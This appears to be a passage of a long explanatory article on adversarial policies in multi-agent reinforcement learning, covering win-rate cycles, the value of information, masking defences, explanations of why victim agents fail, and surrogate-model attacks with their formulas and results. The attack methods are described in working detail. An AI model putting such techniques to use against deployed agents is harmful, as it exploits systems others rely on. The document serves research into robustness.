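The four win rates in You Shall Not Pass form a loop, which Gleave and colleagues drew in their talk slides. The masked runner beats the adversary in 99 per cent of games, the adversary beats the normal runner in 86 per cent, the normal runner beats the regular blocker in 53 per cent, and the regular blocker beats the masked runner in 78 per cent.

A game is transitive if its policies can be ranked so that higher-ranked ones beat lower-ranked ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a stricter definition. Let $\phi(v, w)$ measure how well policy $v$ does against policy $w$, for instance its probability of winning minus one half. The game is transitive if

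$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w),$$

where $f$ is a rating that depends on one policy alone. The Elo ratings used in chess loosen this a little, by passing the difference through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Either way, if one player has a higher rating than another, it should do better against every opponent.

The normal runner's 53 per cent is close to even, so that link in the loop is weak, but the case against a ranking still holds without it. The normal runner does 31 points better than the masked runner against the regular blocker and 85 points worse against the adversary, and no single rating for each runner can account for both results.

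Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each policy's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others. A rough equivalent for You Shall Not Pass, which is not symmetric, assigns each runner and each blocker one number for its strength, chosen so that the sums of these numbers best fit the four success rates. The fitted values miss all four rates by 29 percentage points. For example, the fitted success rate for the normal runner against the adversary is 43 per cent, but the actual rate is 14. Differences in strength change the fitted values by only 13.5 points either way for the runners and 9.5 for the blockers. Among these four policies, the pairing therefore matters more than overall strength. They are not a random sample, because the adversary was trained to beat this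 runner.

Gleave and colleagues found the loop surprising because the human versions of these games look transitive: professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

Cycles are a problem for self-play because each round trains the agent to beat its current opponent. In a transitive game, an agent that beats the latest version of itself also beats all the earlier ones, so small improvements add up. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock can switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each switch beats the previous choice, but the player ends up with the same strategy it started with.

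Gleave suggests that this may be why the self-play policies are vulnerable. The loop makes that possible but doesn't show that it happened, because four policies can form a cycle even if training never went round it. Bansal and colleagues also trained each agent against randomly chosen earlier opponents, which makes it less likely to forget how to beat them. It seems more likely that the runner never met a capable blocker on the ground than that it learned to deal with one and then forgot.

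Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that someone who had only watched rock play paper would conclude that paper is the better choice. A policy that looks inferior could always belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Before the adversary existed, the regular runners and blockers gave little reason to suspect such a cycle here.

### Can information make an agent worse off?

The masked runner does better because it has less information about its opponent. Gleave and colleagues contrast this with statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never harms an ideal Bayesian agent. Such an agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

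Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces similar arguments back to Frank Ramsey and to Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931. Suppose the agent must choose an action $A_j$ without knowing which hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and the action is worth $u_{ij}$ if $H_i$ is. Before choosing, it can make a free observation with possible outcomes $E_k$. Write

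$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

for the amount that outcome $E_k$ contributes to the expected utility of action $A_j$. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each outcome separately. An agent that does not look has to pick one action for all of them. Therefore

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \ \geq\ \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

For example, suppose a blocker is equally likely to stand on the left or the right, and a runner gets through if it picks the other side. A runner that doesn't look gets through half the time, and one that looks gets through every time.

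Wheeler spells out the theorem's premises in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. The agent must be certain that it will choose the best action after observing, its preferences must stay the same, and it must update its beliefs by the rules of conditional probability. The state of the world must also not depend on what the agent chooses. Games often violate this last condition. Wheeler gives an example in which a player gets a payoff of 2 if neither side knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she learns it and her opponent knows that she has. The opponent changes his move because of what she knows, and she loses more from that change than she gains from the information.

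The adversary does not explain the runner's trouble. Its policy is the same in both conditions, and it receives no information about whether the runner is masked.

Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, state that receiving more information cannot lower a player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* likewise finds that each player gains from knowing more. Wheeler's example is not zero-sum, because both players can lose at once.

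It matters who gets the information. In an example from Lehrer and Rosenberg's *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (2003), chance decides which of two small games the players are in. If the two are equally likely, player 1 can expect a payoff of 1/3 when neither player knows which game it is, 1/2 when only player 1 knows, and 1/4 when both know. Removing the runner's mask resembles the case where only player 1 learns something, since the adversary learns nothing new, so at equilibrium it should not hurt the runner.

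Extra information cannot hurt an agent that makes the best use of what it observes, because such an agent can ignore it. The normal runner does not make the best use of its observations. It could get past this adversary 99 per cent of the time by acting exactly as the masked runner does, and it observes everything it needs to do so. But its network is a fixed function of all its inputs, and training never taught it to disregard the opponent's position when that opponent is lying on the ground.

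The result also conflicts less with Good's theorem than it seems to. The theorem is about what an agent expects according to its own probabilities, which can be wrong. Even a perfect Bayesian could do worse by observing its opponent if it had given almost no probability to an opponent like this one and so misread its posture. The adversary is an exception found by deliberate search. Against the regular blocker, which resembles the opponents in the runner's training, seeing the opponent more than doubles the runner's success rate.

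Gleave and colleagues conclude that letting an agent observe more improves its performance in ordinary play but also gives an attacker more ways to influence it.

### Why not leave the mask on?

The slides list masking as a defence, but Gleave's 2020 article rejects it for general use because it hurts the victim against normal opponents. A permanently masked runner loses 78 per cent of its matches against the regular blocker. An attacker could also beat it easily without a strange posture, by using a blocker that stands up and gets in the way, as the regular one already does.

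The runner might do better by wearing the mask only some of the time. If it decided at random before each match, and wore the mask in about a third of them, the four win rates imply that it would win about 43 per cent of matches against either blocker. The normal runner wins only 14 per cent against the adversary. No other masking frequency would guarantee a higher win rate against both blockers. The guarantee does not cover other opponents, and an attacker could train a new adversary against this mixed strategy.

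*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) develops selective masking as a defence in a simpler setting. Defenders move around a graph and try to intercept attackers before they reach a flag. All the defenders follow the same fixed rule. Before the game starts, a central program chooses which part of the graph each defender can observe, so that one might guard a choke point while another gives chase. The chosen masks reduced the expected number of captured flags from 1 to 0 in a small grid and from 2 to 0 on a street map with 200 locations.

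As with the robots, withholding information can help here because the policy is fixed and does not make the best use of everything it observes. But the attackers in this game choose from a set of ready-made rules, and Frost and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the masked defenders. An attacker trained that way is the main threat to the runner, and a mask does not correct the network's response to the adversary's posture.

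## Why do the victims fail?

Masking showed that the runner falls because of the numbers describing its opponent's body, but not why the runner's network turns those numbers into such bad movements. Researchers have suggested several explanations, more than one of which could be true: the input is unlike anything in the victim's training, the attacker controls too many inputs, victims rely on cues an opponent can fake, and self-play gives an agent too narrow an experience.

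### Is the input simply unfamiliar?

Gleave and colleagues examined the victims' networks for signs of unfamiliar input. At every timestep, they recorded the outputs, called activations, of two layers with 64 units each, giving a list of 128 numbers. They collected 20,000 of these lists for a victim playing against each of several opponents.

To measure how unusual a list was, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from matches against one regular opponent. The model describes these activations as 20 overlapping clouds and gives each possible list $h$ a probability density

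$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\Sigma_k$ describes its width and orientation. They tried between 5 and 80 clouds, and 20 fitted held-out data best in most cases. A low value of $\log p(h)$ means that the network is in a state that rarely occurs against the regular opponent.

The adversaries produced the least likely activations in the victims. Opponents that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely but almost never beat the runner or the wrestlers, so unfamiliar activations are not enough to make a victim fail. In most games, other regular opponents produced activations almost as likely as held-out ones from the original opponent, but in Sumo Humans their activations were as unlikely as those from random play. Regular wrestlers win far more matches than random ones, so in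 that game likelihood is a poor guide to how often an opponent wins.

Some of the unlikely activations may result from the victim's fall instead of causing it, because the network's input includes the victim's own joint angles and velocities, which are unusual when it stumbles. Comparing only the timesteps before the victim loses its balance would help settle this.

Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In the map for one of the kickers, activations against the adversary, a random opponent and a regular opponent occupy separate regions. The adversary's points are the most scattered and the regular opponent's the least. The separation agrees with the mixture model, but the scatter is weaker evidence because t-SNE tends to spread out dense groups and shrink sparse ones. The map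 also depends on a setting that controls roughly how many neighbours each point has. They tried eight values and kept the one that gave the clearest map.

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an undated web article, repeats both analyses with newly trained adversaries, one of which stopped the runner in about 70 per cent of matches. The results were broadly the same. The adversaries' activations formed separate groups on the map, and in most cases the mixture model gave them a very low likelihood.

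Changing one thing and keeping everything else the same makes it easier to find out what a network reacts to. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* does this with KataGo, the Go program it attacks, which misjudges positions where a group of connected stones forms a ring. Swapping the colour of a single stone can complete or break the ring. Many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently, even though the group is doomed in both. The paper compares activations layer by layer for such pairs and includes, as a control, changes that affect neither the ring nor the game.

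Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for the runner. It would mean stopping the simulation shortly before a fall, moving the adversary's joints back to ordinary positions one at a time, and checking which change restores the runner's normal movements.

### Does the number of inputs matter?

Work on image classifiers had already suggested that networks with many inputs are easier to fool. Gleave and colleagues proposed that a victim is likewise easier to fool when its opponent controls more of its inputs. This would explain why their attack did much worse in Sumo Ants, where the opponent controls 15 inputs, than in Sumo Humans, where it controls 24.

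An ant is harder to topple, though, so a confused ant may stay standing when a confused humanoid would fall. The number of inputs also cannot explain the differences among the humanoids. All three victims in Sumo Humans receive the same 24 numbers, yet the adversaries' win rates against them ranged from 45 to 88 per cent. A cleaner experiment would train several humanoid victims, hide some of the opponent's joints from some of them, and attack them all.

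In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) changed the number of inputs without changing the bodies. They used Simple Push, a game in which an aggressor and a defender move around a plane with two landmarks. Only the defender knows which landmark is the real target. The game is zero-sum, and the defender does well by staying close to the target while the aggressor is far from it.

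In this plain version, the 2019 attack found no adversary that outperformed an ordinary self-play opponent. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which each agent sends its opponent one of 50 tokens at every step. The tokens don't affect movement or reward, and neither agent has a reason to send its opponent anything useful, so a perfect agent would ignore them.

With the channel in place, the attack worked. After training for 25 million timesteps, as long as the victim had, an adversarial defender earned almost twice the return of a self-play defender. An adversarial aggressor was much weaker and needed about 20 million timesteps to match a self-play aggressor. In a smaller test of different channel sizes, the attack succeeded with 50 or more tokens and failed with fewer than 25.

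This fits the hypothesis better than the comparison of ants and humanoids does, but it has three other possible explanations:

- The added inputs are useless as well as numerous, so the victim may fail because it never learned to ignore them.
- Czempin and Gleave found that training became slower and less stable as the channel grew, so the victims with large channels may simply have been worse players.
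- With more tokens available, each one may turn up less often in training. A token that self-play opponents hardly ever sent would be almost new to the victim.

Adding 50 useful inputs instead of 50 useless ones would help to separate these explanations.

In their other game, Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. On average, the adversaries needed fewer than 15 million timesteps to outperform victims that had trained for 25 million. But some of the five victims were hard to beat, even though all five had the same inputs. Czempin and Gleave believed that these were the lowest-dimensional games in which anyone had found an adversarial policy. They concluded that an attack needs fewer inputs than researchers had thought, but they still considered the number of inputs important.

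Theoretical work on classifiers suggests that vulnerability may depend on the gap between the number of inputs and the number of independent ways in which the training data vary, rather than on the number of inputs alone. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), smaller changes can fool the classifier as this gap grows, provided they go in directions in which the data never varied.

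A regular blocker's arms, legs and trunk move together as it runs, so its 24 numbers probably vary in far fewer than 24 independent ways. A contorted body on the ground breaks this coordination. If the theory carries over to the robots, the gap between the total count of numbers and the number of independent ways they vary should predict how easy a victim is to attack better than the total of 15 or 24 does. Researchers could estimate this gap from recordings of regular matches. However, the theory is about tiny changes to the input, and an adversary lying on the ground makes a large one.

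Larger games also seem to help a different kind of attack, in which the attacker removes some of the victim's available actions. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a trained attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a poker game with 50 states to 4.8 times in a variant with 5,531. This attack does not rely on what the victim observes of an opponent, so the result does not test the hypothesis about inputs.

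### Can an irrelevant bystander stop a robot?

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) showed that an attacker can succeed while controlling very few of the victim's inputs. In its simulation, a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks around on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The robot observes about a dozen numbers, which give the exact position of everything and how many boxes each is holding. The human can change little except the two coordinates of its position, which have nothing to do with the robot's task.

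The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for placing it on the cart, up to a total of 6. It loses 0.005 points per timestep, and an episode lasts at most 500 timesteps. Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO, each for 800,000 timesteps alongside a human that chose its actions at random. All five then scored close to the maximum. Next, they froze the robots and trained three adversarial humans against each, rewarding them for lowering the robot's score.

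Robots lost much of their score against at least one of their own adversaries, and the largest drop was 126 per cent. Drops can exceed 100 per cent because a robot that does nothing for a whole episode ends with −2.5 points. The typical adversary stayed in a small area near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped moving. In one episode, a robot stopped on its way to the second box and did not move again before time ran out.

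This is cleaner evidence of a malfunction than any of the robot games provide, because the human cannot block or touch the robot and has no plan that the robot could sensibly anticipate. The result also makes a simple version of the dimensionality hypothesis hard to defend, since two numbers were enough to make the robot fail.

Lim and Soh suspected that the robots had seen too little in training because the random human, which picks a new action at every step, mostly stays near its starting point. They trained new robots with a human that kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. In open space, this human gets roughly three times as far from its starting point in the same number of steps.

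The adversarial effect disappeared. Every new robot averaged at least 5.27 points against every adversary tested. The task, algorithm and inputs had not changed, so the wider range of human movement is the obvious explanation. But Lim and Soh do not explicitly say whether they trained these adversaries afresh against the new robots. If they reused the old ones, the experiment shows resistance only to known attacks.

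The robots trained with the shuffling human had not learned to ignore it. The simplest way for a network to ignore an input is to reduce the weights attached to it to zero, and these weights stayed well above zero. A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose that a model's output is a weighted sum of independent inputs and that training reduces the squared error by gradient descent. At each step, the remaining error in a weight is multiplied by

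$$1 - \eta\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the input and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. If $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, less than 0.01 per cent of the error remains after 100 steps. If the input has only a hundredth of that variance, about 90 per cent remains.

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) makes a related argument about classifiers. For example, wing size separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have larger wings than a hummingbird. To get these cases right, a classifier also has to use a feature such as the beak. If that feature varies much less in the data than wing size does, the classifier takes much longer to learn to use it.

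If the human barely moves during training, the robot's input for the human's position barely varies. The weights on that input could keep roughly their random starting values while the rest of the network adjusts to the human's usual position. If the human later stands in a corner, those weights would shift the network's output and could stop the robot.

This account does not easily explain why Lim and Soh's adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained against. One robot's score fell by 6.05 points against an adversary trained on a different robot, and in one case such an adversary did more damage than those trained on the victim itself. Leftover random weights would differ from robot to robot. However, all the robots lacked experience of a human standing in certain parts of the map.

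The weights on the human's position also stayed above zero in the robots trained with the better walker, although these robots were not vulnerable. Lim and Soh think these robots had learned to respond correctly to the human in any position, but did not test this. They also leave open whether the weakness comes from neural networks in general or from PPO.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) reports that irrelevant inputs harm agents even without an attacker. A large enough network could learn to ignore them, but with limited training it can overweight inputs that happen to correlate with the state or with progress through an episode. The paper proposes letting the agent test which inputs its actions affect, then hiding the others before training starts. This might have protected Lim and Soh's robots, but it is less suitable for the runner, which needs the position of a regular blocker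 as an input. The method also assumes that the irrelevant inputs do not react to the agent's policy, whereas an adversary has been trained to exploit that policy.

The runner already copes with limp and thrashing bodies, so inexperience with opponents on the ground doesn't fully explain its failure. More plausibly, it is unprepared for a small set of postures that neither a limp nor a random opponent takes. The number of inputs does matter here, because covering two inputs at ten values each takes 100 combinations, while covering 24 takes $10^{24}$. Many of these combinations are physically impossible postures, but far too many remain for any training run to cover. Although a better walker can visit most of a small map, no blocker can show the runner every posture a humanoid can take.

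### Do victims rely on cues that an opponent can fake?

A victim may also fail because it relies on a normally informative cue. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a clear case in the Atari game Pong. The computer-controlled enemy always follows the ball, so its paddle shows roughly how high the ball is. Agents learned to position their own paddle based on the enemy's. When the researchers made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing, an agent that normally scored well could not catch the ball.

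Importance maps, the usual method for inspecting such an agent, did not reveal the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, and they marked the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that choose actions from named features, such as the distance between two objects. They corrected the fault in these agents by deleting the enemy's position from the features.

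Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar shortcuts in 17 Atari games. They made about 30 changes, most of which should make a game easier or leave it equally hard. One change stops the cars on a road that the player has to cross. Another stops the opponent in Pong from moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Every type of agent they tested did worse on the changed games overall, while the 128 participants in a human study adapted far better.

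No attacker chose these changes to hurt a particular agent, so reliance on shortcuts appears to be common in agents trained this way. The evidence for the runner is less direct. Gleave and colleagues suggest that it uses features that help against a regular blocker but that an opponent can easily manipulate. Their evidence is that, after fine-tuning against both the adversary and the regular blocker, the runner resisted the adversary but lost 57 per cent of its matches against the regular blocker, up from 48 per cent.

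This could mean that the runner had given up a useful but risky cue, that a small network cannot easily learn to handle two very different opponents, or that the network needed more training. Nobody has identified a specific cue for the runner the way Delfosse and colleagues did for the Pong agent. The Pong agent was easier to diagnose because its cue is a single number with an obvious connection to the ball.

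### Narrow experience and local equilibria

Self-play can leave gaps in an agent's experience. Once the blockers can stand and run, the runner trains mostly against upright opponents. If the runner and blocker then settle into a local equilibrium, as Gleave suspects, further training mostly repeats familiar situations and doesn't correct the runner's responses to other postures.

An adversary with random initial weights can escape this pattern. Gleave and colleagues expect it to start outside the victim's "attractive basin", the region from which training would lead back to the familiar style of play.

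Lim and Soh's experiment helps separate the two parts of this argument. The human in their robots' training moved at random, so the robots did not learn by self-play and no equilibrium was involved. Narrow experience was enough to make them vulnerable, and self-play is only one way to produce such experience.

Self-play can also fail because it never settles. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that naive self-play has no general guarantee of convergence and can produce catastrophic results. Suppose that one player chooses a number $x$ to maximise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The equilibrium is at $(0, 0)$. If both follow their gradients with step size $\eta$, then

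$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_t,$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Every step takes the players further from the equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from it doubles in about 140 steps. *GARIP* (2026) shows this outward spiral in small games and proposes pulling each player towards a running average of its past policies, which brings both close to the equilibrium.

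A spiral and a local equilibrium are different problems, and researchers do not know which, if either, affected the robots. Czempin and Gleave also mention that the victim's network may be unable to represent the best policy.

Training against more varied opponents should widen a victim's experience, but it can reduce ordinary performance. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training methods for a card game. Agents trained only against their current selves won 43.5 per cent of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 40.6 per cent for agents trained against earlier versions of themselves. The paper suggests that older opponents provide a less focused learning signal when training time is short. The comparison used ordinary opponents, so it does not show which agents an adversary would find easier to beat, but it does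 show why a developer who measures only ordinary performance might train agents only against their current selves.

If victims are vulnerable because they miss the equilibrium, training them closer to it should make them harder to attack. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing this. Its training method keeps several candidate policies for each player, usually two, and trains each against the strongest opposing candidate. In seven toy games with known equilibria, the method reached the equilibrium every time. Ordinary self-play reached it in only 2 of 14 cases, counting each player separately.

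They then attacked victims trained by both methods in the four robot games, a three-dimensional version of Pong and StarCraft II. The adversaries won more often on average than the victims' own training partners did against self-play victims, but less often than the training partners did against the new victims. In the videos, the adversaries facing the new victims no longer behaved strangely, which suggests that these victims had no obvious malfunction left to exploit. There was little difference in Sumo Ants, because the attack works poorly in that game anyway.

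Ding reports a similar pattern in six two-player Atari games, where agents trained to find an equilibrium were harder to exploit than those trained by two established methods. *GARIP* does not clearly show this pattern. In Coin Game, a small game, the researchers froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it with PPO, much as in the attack on the robots. The opponents earned an average of −1.72 against agents from naive self-play and −0.04 against agents trained against an average of past policies, a method with better theoretical guarantees. Lower scores are better for the agent, so naive self-play did better on average, but the difference may be chance because the spreads were 2.22 and 2.84 over ten runs.

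The *PATROL* experiment supports the equilibrium account but does not prove it. No one can compute the equilibrium of the robot games, so Guo and colleagues inferred from match results that their victims were closer to it. A failed attack in these games also shows only that PPO found no better opponent within 30 million timesteps. Finally, their victims trained against a different range of opponents and with a different objective, and either change could have made them more robust.

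One could separate the two explanations by training runners through ordinary self-play but replacing the blocker in some matches with a body that holds a random posture on the ground. This would widen the runner's experience without giving it stronger opponents. If a newly trained adversary could no longer win from the ground, narrow experience would be the better explanation. If it still won, either the random postures did not include the ones that make the runner fail, or the runner needs opponents that actively look for its mistakes.

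## How can an attacker use a model of the victim?

An attack may fail only because PPO searched badly. The original attack rewards only wins, so the adversary gets the same reward when the runner stumbles badly and recovers as when the runner goes past undisturbed. An adversary that has found part of a winning posture therefore gets no reward for moving closer to the rest.

Wu and colleagues use surrogate models, which are networks the attacker trains to imitate the victim or to predict what the victim will observe. The attacker cannot inspect the victim's weights but can use the surrogate's to calculate how a small change in the adversary's movement would change the victim's next action. An attacker could instead write a reward for making the runner stumble, but they argue that someone would have to design a new reward of this kind for every game.

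### Rewarding the adversary for disturbing the victim

Wu and colleagues assume that self-play has taught the victim a nearly optimal action for each situation, so pushing it towards a very different action should make it play worse. The attacker should change the victim's observation as little as possible, because a very different situation might call for a different action anyway. Huang and colleagues used the same idea to attack Atari agents, with edited pixels in place of body movements.

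Each round of training has five steps:

1. The current adversary plays a batch of matches against the frozen victim. The attacker records both players' actions, the victim's observations and the adversary's rewards.
2. The attacker uses these recordings to train two surrogates. $F$ predicts the victim's action from its observation. $H$ predicts the victim's next observation from its present one and both players' actions.
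3. For each recorded timestep, the attacker computes a weight $\lambda$ that is high when the victim's action depends mostly on what it observes of the adversary.
4. PPO updates the adversary to maximise its usual clipped objective plus $\lambda$ times a term for disturbing the victim.
5. The attacker updates the adversary's value function as in ordinary PPO.

In You Shall Not Pass, the victim observes 380 numbers and sends out 17 motor commands. $F$ has two hidden layers of 64 units, half the width of the victim's own. Its training ignores small errors and penalises the squares of larger ones:

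$$\sum_i \max\big(|F_i(o_v) - a_{v,i}| - 0.05,\ 0\big)^2.$$

$H$ has the same kind of loss, with a tolerance of 1 instead of 0.05.

For the disturbance term, let $\hat a_\alpha$ be the action that the updated adversary would take at time $t$. The surrogate $H$ predicts what the victim would observe next,

$$\hat o = H\big(o_v^{(t)}, a_v^{(t)}, \hat a_\alpha\big),$$

and the term compares this prediction, and the victim's likely response to it, with what happened in the recorded match:

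$$L_{ad} = \big\lVert F(\hat o) - a_v^{(t+1)} \big\rVert_1 - \big\lVert \hat o - o_v^{(t+1)} \big\rVert_1.$$

The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The first part rewards a change in the victim's action, and the second part penalizes the change in its observation.

To set the weight, the attacker calculates how strongly each number in the observation affects the output of $F$, and normalises the results to get a list of importance scores $\tilde g$. A mask $M$ keeps the numbers that describe the adversary and sets all others to zero. Then

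$$I = \big\lVert F(o_v) - F(o_v \odot \tilde g \odot M) \big\rVert_\infty, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + I},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the subscript $\infty$ picks out the largest difference. If $F$ outputs nearly the same action when it receives only the adversary's numbers, $I$ is small and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Wu and colleagues then normalise the weights to lie between 0 and 1.

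### One timestep with invented numbers

Suppose the runner observes only two numbers, its own lean and the height of the blocker's knee, and chooses a single motor command. Suppose also that the surrogate has learned

$$F = \text{lean} + 3 \times \text{knee}.$$

At time $t$ the lean is 0.2 and the knee height is 0.1, so $F$ gives a command of 0.5. The knee has three times the influence of the lean, so with the larger score scaled to 1, the importance scores are 1/3 for the lean and 1 for the knee. The mask removes the lean, which leaves a command of 0.3. Therefore $I = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. If the runner instead relied mainly on its lean, with $F = 3 \times \text{lean} + \text{knee}$, the same calculation would give a weight of 0.6.

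Suppose that in the recorded match the next observation and command were again (0.2, 0.1) and 0.5. The attacker can now compare two other movements:

| Adversary's movement | Predicted lean and knee | Predicted command | Change in command | Change in observation | $L_{ad}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the knee slightly | 0.2, 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Shove the runner | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

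Raising the knee adds $0.83 \times 0.10 \approx 0.08$ to the objective. The shove changes the command twice as much but adds nothing, because the runner's observation changes by the same amount.

The formula penalizes changes to the observation but doesn't limit them, so it doesn't keep the adversary close to an ordinary posture. If the adversary raised its knee to 0.3, the command would change by 0.6 and the observation by 0.2, so the term would rise to 0.4.

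### Did the surrogates help?

In You Shall Not Pass, the new attack won about 60 per cent of matches on average, compared with about 50 per cent for plain PPO. It reached a 50 per cent win rate after about 11 million timesteps, while plain PPO took about 20 million. Its results also varied less from run to run.

Wu and colleagues also tested their attack in Roboschool Pong, where each agent moves a paddle and observes 13 numbers. The attack won 100 per cent of games and plain PPO won 90 per cent. The attack reached a 50 per cent win rate after 1.0 million timesteps, and PPO reached it after 1.3 million. Pong provides weaker evidence that an adversary can win by disturbing its victim, because a player normally has to return the ball to win, and an adversary could reach 100 per cent by playing well.

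Several variations in You Shall Not Pass help to show where the extra 10 points came from:

| Weight on the disturbance term | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| No such term (plain PPO) | 50% |
| Constant: 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08 | 50% |
| Computed from random importance scores | 40% |
| Computed from the surrogate's importance scores | 60% |
| As above, with the victim's true network in place of $F$ | 60% |

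The surrogates did not improve the attack when the weight was constant. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack has to disturb the victim at the right moments. The constants are a poor control for this because they are all below 0.1, while the computed weight can range from 0 to 1. The random scores are a better control because they go through the same formula, and they made the attack worse than plain PPO.

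Replacing $F$ with the victim's real network made almost no difference, so errors in copying the victim did not limit the attack much. The choice of distance measure mattered more. When the researchers measured changes by Euclidean distance instead of by sums of absolute differences, the attack did worse than plain PPO. They attribute this to the large number of inputs, and Euclidean distance did work well in Pong.

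### Predicting the victim's next move

A surrogate can also help the adversary during play. Bui and colleagues train an imitator of the victim alongside the adversary and give the adversary the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. The adversary can then choose its movement based on that prediction.

The imitator learns by generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the victim's recorded play from the imitator's, and the imitator earns reward when the discriminator classifies its play as the victim's. The imitator has to play its own matches against the adversary during training, so the attacker needs a simulator where it can replace the victim with the imitator.

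The adversary keeps changing during training, so the victim keeps entering situations that the imitator has not yet learned. Bui and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as the adversary converges. Their bound on the error is proportional to the square root of a measure of how far the current adversary is from the final one. It also contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this factor is 9,900, so the bound is of little use for estimating the imitator's accuracy in an actual run.

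In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to reduce the adversary's reward. This makes the imitator a somewhat stronger player than the victim and gives it something to learn from early on, when there are few recordings.

### Looking for states that matter to the victim

The surrogate used by Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, estimates how well the victim can expect to do from each state. It learns to satisfy

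$$V_v(s_t) \approx r_v + \gamma V_v(s_{t+1}),$$

so the attacker must know the victim's reward $r_v$ but needs neither its actions nor its network.

The surrogate helps compute a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The calculation uses two more networks, one with fixed random weights and another that learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states visited so far. The bonus is the size of the second network's error, which is large on states unlike those it has trained on. Gong and colleagues give both networks the output of the surrogate's second-to-last layer instead of the raw state. A state then counts as unfamiliar if it differs from earlier ones in ways that affect how well the victim is likely to do.

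The bonus measures how new a state is to the adversary, because the second network trains only on the adversary's matches. The paper describes these states as ones that the victim does not know, but a posture that the victim met many times in self-play would still earn a bonus the first time the adversary tried it.

Both this attack and the imitation attack build on Guo and colleagues' attack, which also rewards the adversary for reducing the victim's reward. The table gives win rates with and without the additions, and shows the enhanced version of the imitation attack.

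| Game | Guo and colleagues, rerun by Bui and colleagues | With imitator | Guo and colleagues, rerun by Gong and colleagues | With curiosity only | With curiosity and surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 89% | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 68% | 67% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Sumo Humans | 36% | 72% | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Sumo Ants | 2% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Run to Goal, ants | – | – | 3% | 10% | 27% |
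| StarCraft II | – | – | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The imitator doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans but did not raise it in You Shall Not Pass, where the version without the enhancement won only 58 per cent. Another experiment suggests why. After training the adversaries, Bui and colleagues hid the victim from them by setting the inputs that describe it to zero. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rate fell from 38 to 1 per cent for the regular blocker, but only from 56 to 48 for the plain adversary and from 68 to 65 for Guo and colleagues' adversary. A blocker that wins by holding a posture on the ground hardly needs information about the runner, so predicting the runner's next step helps it little.

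In Sumo Humans, the same treatment cut the win rates of the two older attacks to 0 and 1 per cent, while the enhanced imitation attack still won 66 per cent of its matches. Its adversary still received the imitator's predictions, so it was not completely blind. It had learned to kneel on both knees and dodge the victim's charges, and the predictions are useful for dodging. Some of its wins therefore probably come from better wrestling rather than a malfunction in the victim.

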